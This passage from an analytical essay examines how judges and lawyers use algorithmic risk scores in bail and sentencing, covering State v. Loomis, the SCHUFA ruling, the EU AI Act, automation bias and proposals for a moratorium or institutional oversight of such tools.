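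The plan could work only if the label led judges to order more reports and the reports led them to change sentences. Judges already had settled habits about reports, and these varied by county. Nearly half of those interviewed did not find the reports useful, and in Philadelphia and Allegheny counties, the two most populous, judges could get the same information by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, so a low-risk person facing a minor sentence might spend longer in jail waiting for it than the sentence required.

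The pandemic disrupted the commission's training programme, and several judges asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they did not believe their county had such a tool.

General distrust of algorithms explains only part of this. About half of the judges worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But most wanted more data when sentencing, and some preferred a more detailed tool that their county's probation officers already used. Pruss argues that the main causes were organisational: the counties' habits, the compromises in the design and the poor publicity.

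The sample was small because only 17% of the invited judges agreed to take part, and Pruss has campaigned against the use of such technology in criminal justice. But the judges who agreed to discuss the tool probably knew more about it than their colleagues did. The commission's own data also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. The tool seems to have had very little influence, in which case it neither assisted judges nor replaced them.

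### The same score for richer and poorer defendants

Judges who read a score may interpret it differently depending on the defendant. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan tested this with practising judges, using a vignette, a short written description of an invented case. Such an experiment can vary the defendant's wealth while keeping the crime the same. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the risk assessment increased the difference in sentences between richer and poorer defendants, possibly because it brought to mind negative stereotypes of poor people.

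This seems to conflict with the results from Virginia, where judges were slightly more lenient towards unemployed defendants than towards employed ones with the same score. But the original Virginia formula added points for unemployment, so an unemployed defendant with the same score as an employed one had fewer points for other things, such as past convictions. The Virginia comparison also includes only cases with scores, so it can't show how judges would have treated the same people without them. The vignette experiment tests this directly, but its judges knew that nobody would go to prison because of their answers.

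If the finding holds in real courts, removing poverty from the formula would not be enough to prevent the disparity, because a judge could still see a moderate score as a sign of a temporary problem in a well-off defendant and as confirmation that a poor one is dangerous.

### Defence lawyers who did not use a better forecast

Lawyers can also neglect useful predictions. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (2026), Abrams, Collopy, Stevenson and colleagues gave public defenders software that predicted a client's sentence, which could help them advise the client on whether to accept a plea offer. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure whether it affected sentences.

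Interviews suggested several reasons. The software did not fit easily into the defenders' routines, and they doubted it would help enough to justify the trouble. Some distrusted a prediction that ignored facts they knew about the client, even though it was more accurate than their own. The design also raised ethical questions that reduced their trust.

Judges might resist a tool because it threatens their authority or because they have aims other than accuracy. Those reasons apply much less to a defender who wants to know what sentence to expect. The experiment suggests that habit alone can keep people from using a good forecast, so researchers should not assume that every ignored recommendation reflects a considered judgment. This also helps explain Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that tools have so far had at most modest effects on sentencing.

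### When would an algorithm be good enough to pass sentence?

Courts have allowed risk scores at sentencing only as one consideration among others, as Wisconsin's Supreme Court did in *State v. Loomis* (2016). An obvious test of whether an algorithm could ever perform well enough to replace the judge is whether its sentences would be at least as good as the judge's. That test requires a way to measure how good a sentence is.

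The easiest way to evaluate a sentencing algorithm is to check how closely it matches past sentences, but, as in the study of mugshots and bail, an algorithm can score well by copying judges' mistakes. A system trained to copy Virginia's sentences would also copy the longer sentences that judges gave Black defendants.

Reoffending is a better measure of one purpose of punishment, but judging sentences by it alone would favour imprisoning every offender for life. To avoid that, somebody has to decide how much punishment is too much for a given reduction in crime.

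Consistency is a less neutral goal than it might seem, because people who disagree about punishment also disagree about which cases are similar. Stevenson and Doleac build consistency into their simulation, where people above the cut-off with the same score and guideline sentence always get the same sentence. But a rule that gave everyone 10 years would also be perfectly consistent, so it matters which cases a rule treats as similar. If youth reduces blame, a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old with the same score should not get the same sentence.

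The remaining option is to measure how far each sentence is from the right one. Suppose everyone agrees that four offenders each deserve 12 months.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total distance from 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 6 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 12 months |
| Algorithm | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 12 months |

The judge and the algorithm are equal in total distance from the deserved sentences. A strict retributivist, who wants each offender to get exactly what they deserve, might prefer the judge, who gets two sentences exactly right. Someone who treats desert only as a maximum, as limiting retributivism does, would prefer the algorithm because it never exceeds 12 months. A utilitarian could not choose without knowing how much crime each set of sentences would prevent. So even if people agree on what each offender deserves, they need a theory of punishment to decide which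 errors are worse.

Claims that an algorithm has outperformed judges at sentencing face a serious objection, because they must rely on some view of what punishment is for, and there is no agreed view. Garrett and Monahan point out that a pure retributivist would reject any use of risk at sentencing. More accurate predictions could not answer the retributivist's objection.

One reply is that nobody can show that judges' sentences are good enough either, and courts still have to sentence people. But a judge can weigh the purposes of sentencing differently from case to case and explain the result to the person being sentenced. An algorithm's designers have to fix the weights in advance or estimate them from past sentences.

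A legislature could choose the weights, much as it already sets maximum sentences. The choice would then have democratic authority, though philosophers would still disagree about whether it was right. This is probably the strongest case for a binding algorithm, but it requires legislators who are willing to say openly how many months a higher risk should add to a sentence. As with bail, they also could not list every reason for an exception in advance.

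Another reply is that people with different theories of punishment can still agree on some improvements. Almost everyone would want to remove differences in sentences caused by a judge's tiredness or racial bias. An algorithm could remove them, but it might also remove leniency towards the young, which many people would want to keep.

The most promising basis for agreement is a rule that only reduces sentences, like the one the Model Penal Code suggests for people with unusually low risk. Utilitarians could accept shorter sentences for people who pose little danger if the sentences still deterred others. Limiting retributivists could accept them too, as long as the punishment was not too light for the crime. A strict retributivist would still object that two people who committed the same crime deserve the same punishment.

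Virginia's risk assessment tool recommended only leniency, but judges apparently became harsher towards people who did not get the recommendation. Even if legislators accept the principle of a binding rule for low-risk offenders, the rule could make judges harsher towards other offenders, unless legislators also limited the sentences those offenders could receive.

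## What the law requires, and whether review by a judge works

Governments that allow algorithms in serious decisions usually require that a person stay in charge. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, court rulings and guidelines that take this approach. Such rules need a way to distinguish advice from a decision, and they assume that the person in charge can catch the algorithm's mistakes.

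### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on the subject is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors charged Loomis with five offences, alleging that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement allowed the judge to take the other charges into account.

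Before sentencing, Judge Scott Horne received a background report with Loomis's COMPAS scores, which were high for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor cited them. Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime and because Loomis's history and the risk assessment suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

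Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures, for three reasons:

- **Secrecy.** He could not check the scores because Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that appeared in the report, and could argue that the scores were wrong.
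- **Group data.** He had a right to an individual sentence, but COMPAS compares people with groups. The court agreed that the tool can identify only high-risk groups, and held that a judge could still weigh a score alongside facts about the individual.
- **Gender.** COMPAS takes gender into account. The court held that this makes the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender.

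The reply about secrecy is the weakest. A defendant who can see the answers used to calculate the score can correct a wrong number of arrests, but can't tell whether the secret formula gives arrests too much weight.

The court upheld Loomis's sentence without dissent. It held that judges may use COMPAS to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the terms of that supervision. They may not use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it can't be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether supervision would be safe. Judges must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

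Any background report with COMPAS scores must now list these limits and warn the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change
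- the tool's purpose was to help corrections staff with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

The court expected officials to update the list of warnings as new research appeared. The warnings don't specify how much caution a judge should use, so a judge who learns that "some studies" have raised questions about race can't tell whether to discount a high score slightly or ignore it.

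In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the justices themselves had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would have required sentencing judges to discuss a tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record.

### What "determinative" means

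Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that a judge may "consider" a COMPAS score, weighing it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. Her distinction is similar to the one between assisting the judge and replacing the judge, but it is hard to apply in borderline cases.

A judge might think the facts justify either probation or a year in jail, and choose jail because of a high risk score. The score is determinative in the sense that the sentence would have been different without it, but not in the sense that nothing else supports the sentence.

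The requirement for independent support suggests the narrower meaning, under which the score may decide a close case. But the court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because Horne later said that it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, which suggests the wider meaning, under which the score can never change a sentence. Green calls the reasoning contradictory, because such a score would have no use. That criticism applies to the wider meaning. The narrower one is coherent, but it gives defendants much less protection than the court's language implies.

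The limits also conflict with the permitted uses. A judge may use a low score to keep someone out of prison, but may not use a score to determine whether someone goes there. For many offenders, deciding whether they can live safely under supervision is nearly the same as deciding whether they should go to prison. The law professor Christopher Slobogin, quoted in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, expected a high score to still make a minimum sentence "much less likely", other things being equal. Virginia's experience supports him, since judges there apparently became harsher towards people who were not labelled low-risk.

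It is also hard to prove that a judge broke the rules. In Wisconsin, a defendant has to show by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor, and the main evidence is the judge's own explanation. Horne said that COMPAS had made no difference to Loomis's sentence, but he said this only after Loomis had challenged it. He may well have been right, but even an honest judge can't be sure how he would have decided without a score he had already seen.

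### Rules in other states

*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted in 2016 that other states had different rules. Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider the results of a risk assessment, and Washington required them to do so if a report was available. Indiana's Supreme Court had held in *Malenchik v. State* (2010) that scores could help a judge decide how an offender should serve a sentence but not how long it should be.

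Oklahoma required a risk assessment to determine whether an offender was eligible for community punishment. If officials apply such a requirement strictly, a score can rule out a sentencing option before the judge considers the case. The score then partly determines the sentence, even though a judge still pronounces it.

Idaho later dealt with secrecy more directly than Wisconsin had. Its 2019 law on pretrial tools opens the data and documents behind them to public inspection and bars their makers from citing trade secrets to block a defendant's request for evidence. To challenge a score, a defendant still needs a lawyer with the time and expertise to use this information, which is unlikely at a five-minute bail hearing.

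### When European law treats a score as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts "solely" automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve every automated recommendation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in a case about credit scores, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a woman known as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

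The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on the result. A German court had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases when the applicant's score was too low. As Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out, the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding.

The CJEU was worried about a gap in accountability. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring because it had made no decision, and the bank could not because it didn't know how the scoring worked. A defendant faces a similar problem when the sentencing judge doesn't know the formula the company used to calculate the defendant's COMPAS score.

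Automated decisions remain lawful after the ruling if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and includes suitable safeguards. Those safeguards must include the right to have a human intervene, to give one's side and to challenge the result.

The ruling doesn't directly govern criminal cases either. A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers criminal justice authorities' use of personal data, and Green notes that it contains similar restrictions. It is uncertain whether courts would apply the ruling's reasoning about credit scores to risk scores.

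If they did, the European test could give different answers from *Loomis*. Suppose three judges each sentence 100 people with a high risk score.

| | Sent to prison | Reasons given | Under *Loomis* | By analogy with SCHUFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 98 | The score alone | Unlawful | The score is probably the decision |
| Judge B | 98 | The score, the crime and the record | Probably lawful | The score may still be the decision |
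| Judge C | 60 | The score alone | Unlawful in those 60 cases | The score is probably not the decision |

*Loomis* depends mainly on the reasons a judge gives, while the European test depends on what usually happens to people with a given score. The example of Judge B shows the advantage of the European test, because a judge can add standard reasons to every order without weighing them. But 98 prison sentences don't prove that Judge B deferred to the score, since all 98 people may have committed crimes serious enough to send them to prison anyway.

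Most of the American tools described earlier would count as advice under the European test, because judges reject their recommendations so often. But Kentucky's administrative release involves no judge. In Europe it would probably need a law authorising it and providing safeguards, even though its only direct effect is to release people.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risks. It bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

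Tools that assess the risk of reoffending can avoid the ban if they don't rely on profiling alone, but they generally fall into the Act's high-risk category. Annex III lists tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess this risk, as well as AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case.

The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other information contradicts it. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges but should not replace them.

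Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The National Law Review confirms that the delay covers AI in law enforcement. The delay does not affect the ban on predicting crime from profiling alone, which has applied since February 2, 2025.

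A system already in use before December 2027 generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same. An unchanged tool in a probation office could therefore stay in use until then without meeting the oversight requirements.

It is also unclear how many courtroom tools the Act covers. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer, from the information it receives, how to produce an output. A machine-learning model clearly qualifies, but a points checklist that a clerk could add up by hand might not. If simple checklists are exempt, a court could avoid the Act's duties by choosing a cruder tool, even though judges would be about as likely to defer to its score.

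### Can people catch a tool's mistakes?

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that these rules rest on an assumption nobody has properly tested. Of the 41 policies he examined, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. He concludes that most research shows people can't oversee algorithms in any of these ways.

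Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to avoid, and they don't apply to tools that already have a person in charge, as most courtroom tools do. Policies that require meaningful input are more demanding. Together, they require the overseer to have the authority to disagree, understand the tool and consider all the relevant information. Judges usually have the authority, but they can find it hard to understand a tool, as the justices in *Loomis* did, and automation bias may make it hard for them to give other information its proper weight.

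Automation bias causes two kinds of error. In an omission error, people fail to act because the system did not alert them. A judge might not ask about threats to a witness because the form is marked "low risk". In a commission error, people follow the system's advice despite evidence against it. A judge would make this error by learning that Owen, the invented defendant, was in hospital when he missed his hearing, and still setting money bail because he missed it. Green cites research showing that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

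In one example, London police officers who reviewed matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. But officers looking for a suspect may want to find a match, while judges at a bail hearing have different incentives and hear a defence lawyer argue against the score.

In laboratory experiments closer to bail and sentencing, Green and Yiling Chen, and separately Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, studied how people use algorithmic advice when they make predictions. In Green's summary, the advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but people usually misjudge when to depart from it. He and Chen also found racial bias in how participants used the advice.

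Advice can help even when people use it badly, as an invented example shows. Suppose a person predicts 60 out of 100 cases correctly without help, and a tool predicts 70 correctly. When given the tool's advice, the person follows it in 80 cases and rejects it in 20. If the person is right to reject it in eight of those cases and wrong in 12, they get 70 + 8 − 12 = 66 right. They make six fewer errors than they would without the advice, but they would have made 10 fewer by always following it.

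A risk score may also change what people think the decision is about. Green cites experiments in which risk assessments led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations in simulated bail and sentencing decisions. A judge affected in this way may sincerely believe that the score was only one factor. The warnings in *Loomis* don't address this problem, because they mainly concern the score's accuracy. Even a perfectly accurate score could distract a judge from how much the offender was to blame.

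Explanations of how a tool works don't reliably help. According to Green, some experiments found that explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. A more promising approach is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the tool's advice. A judge could write down a provisional order, look at the score, and then explain any change. This would also create a record of the tool's influence, whereas *Loomis* relies on the judge's memory of it. Judges might still anticipate the score when making their first decision, or refuse to do the extra work in a short hearing.

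Green's pessimism has a plausible explanation. Officials usually adopt a tool because they think it predicts better than people do. They then ask those same people to find its errors, which can be harder than making a prediction from scratch.

But a judge can notice that the tool lacks an important fact without being better than it at forecasting. Owen's lawyer can point out that he was in hospital, and the judge needs no special skill to see why that matters. Green mentions one encouraging case of this sort, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that helps them decide which families to investigate. Review may therefore work better for catching mistakes in the record than for second-guessing a correct calculation.

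### What judges do in practice

Automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a tool, is not the main problem in American courts. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia rejected more than half of the lenient recommendations they received, Pennsylvania's judges mostly ignored the state's sentencing tool, and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) changed decisions in Dane County only modestly. There are exceptions, such as a judge who admitted going straight to the score when he was rushed.

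Green recognises that judges often depart from algorithmic advice, so this evidence doesn't refute his argument. He objects that these departures are usually harmful, mainly because judges detain people whom the tool would release. The study of the mid-Atlantic city supports him, since about 90% of judges there did worse than the tool, but the Dane County trial does not, because following the tool alone would have led to more needless money bail than the judge's decisions did. A 2022 review of research predates the analysis of that trial, which was published in 2024.

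Green also overstates the evidence on race. He writes that risk assessments have worsened racial disparities in pretrial detention because judges treat Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, and he cites studies of Kentucky and Virginia, among others. But the Virginia study is about sentencing and found no evidence of such an effect statewide, and Albright's later analysis of Kentucky traced most of the gap to differences between judges.

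Whether an override is harmful can also depend on values. Virginia's judges, for example, were lenient with young offenders, which would count as bad oversight in an experiment that measured only the accuracy of predictions.

The field evidence weakens the common proposal to treat frequent disagreement with an algorithm as proof of real oversight. Green notes that European data protection authorities and the UK's privacy regulator have both suggested that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But in Dane County the judge matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it, so frequent agreement does not by itself show that a judge is deferring to the tool. A target for overrides would encourage judges to reject good advice in easy cases, and meeting it would not necessarily mean they were examining cases more closely.

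### Who answers for the decision

Green also argues that requiring human oversight can make flawed tools seem acceptable. Officials who would never let a tool jail people by itself may approve it if a judge has to sign the order. But if the judge can't correct the tool's errors, requiring a signature doesn't make the decision safer. In his view, a court that doesn't trust COMPAS enough to use it without human oversight has little reason to trust it with oversight.

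That conclusion is too strong, because a tool that omits important facts may still be useful to someone who knows them. Doctors use thermometers, for example, even though a patient's temperature alone isn't enough to choose a treatment. Green's argument works better against tools with errors that judges can't see, such as those caused by biased arrest data, than against tools with obvious gaps.

Oversight can also shift blame away from the people who chose the tool. After a facial recognition system in Detroit led to a wrongful arrest, the companies behind it and the city's police chief blamed the officers who had used it. The officers had investigated badly, but had not bought the system or set the policy for its use. Green argues that governments can take credit for an algorithm when things go well and blame the person using it when they don't.

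Judges are harder to scapegoat than most front-line officials because they have more independence and authority, and can usually ignore a score without risking their jobs. In Kentucky, the recommendation may have let judges pass some blame to the legislature. But judges don't choose the formula, the training data or the cut-off between risk levels, so if only the judge answers for the result, nobody has to defend those choices.

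The strongest reason to keep the judge is that defendants can address someone who can change the outcome. They can dispute a fact, ask for mercy or offer an alternative, and may get a reason they can challenge on appeal. This matters even if judges predict no better than a tool. According to philosophical work Green cites, justice for individuals requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context. This description fits sentencing better than bail, because a sentence expresses blame.

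The argument holds only if the judge listens and explains the decision, which not all judges do. In the Illinois bail hearings described earlier, judges often gave no reason for their decisions. A published rule would at least let defendants see why they were detained, and voters could hold the legislators who wrote it responsible. But neither voters nor legislators could do much to help a defendant like Owen on the day of his hearing. So the case for human judgment is partly a case for longer hearings, better access to lawyers and proper reasons, and a law that only requires a judge's signature provides none of these.

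### From a moratorium to regulated use

Some reformers want to keep AI out of these decisions, at least for now. *A Line in the Sand*, a 2025 policy brief by Adler, Antoine and Varshney for the non-profit Center for Justice Innovation, calls for a moratorium on any use of AI in criminal justice that would affect people's liberty or pose a substantial risk of harm. This would rule out using AI to decide between detention and release. AI could still summarise case notes, identify clients who need urgent help, or suggest housing and other services, with people overseeing sensitive matters.

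Even for these uses, they want developers to test systems on realistic data before deployment and to keep checking them afterwards. Participants in the meeting behind the brief wanted a body with more power than the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency whose AI standards are voluntary. The brief concedes that many officials would rather experiment than accept a pause.

It is not clear how the moratorium would apply to existing tools. Adler and colleagues are mainly worried about recent AI systems that produce made-up facts or only appear to follow instructions, which the PSA, a nine-factor checklist, can't do. They call pretrial risk assessments "an earlier technology". If the moratorium covered only newer AI, courts could keep using the PSA but could not replace it with a more accurate machine-learning model. If it covered every tool that affects liberty, judges would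 go back to deciding without scores. The Dane County results suggest this might do little harm, but the simulations in New York suggest it would also prevent courts from testing rules that might greatly reduce the number of people jailed.

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that any planned oversight works. The public would also have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. He rejects both a general ban and a switch to fully automated decisions.

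This would move the debate from individual hearings to the choice of tool, where officials can examine error rates and cut-offs properly. The effect of Green's proposal would depend heavily on the standard of proof. If courts needed a randomised trial showing better decisions, the PSA would fail on the Dane County evidence and the proposal would work much like a moratorium. A lower standard might let through tools that have predicted well in past data but have never helped a judge. The proposal also requires evidence to justify using an algorithm, although courts have never had to show that judges decide well without one.

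The AI Act bans a narrow set of predictions and permits other high-risk systems subject to duties that include human oversight. It mentions automation bias, but being aware of a bias doesn't ensure that a judge can resist it. Courts and regulators could use the time before December 2027 to test whether judges who receive the required information make better decisions than judges who don't. A trial like Dane County's would be suitable if it included enough judges and cases to detect a modest difference.
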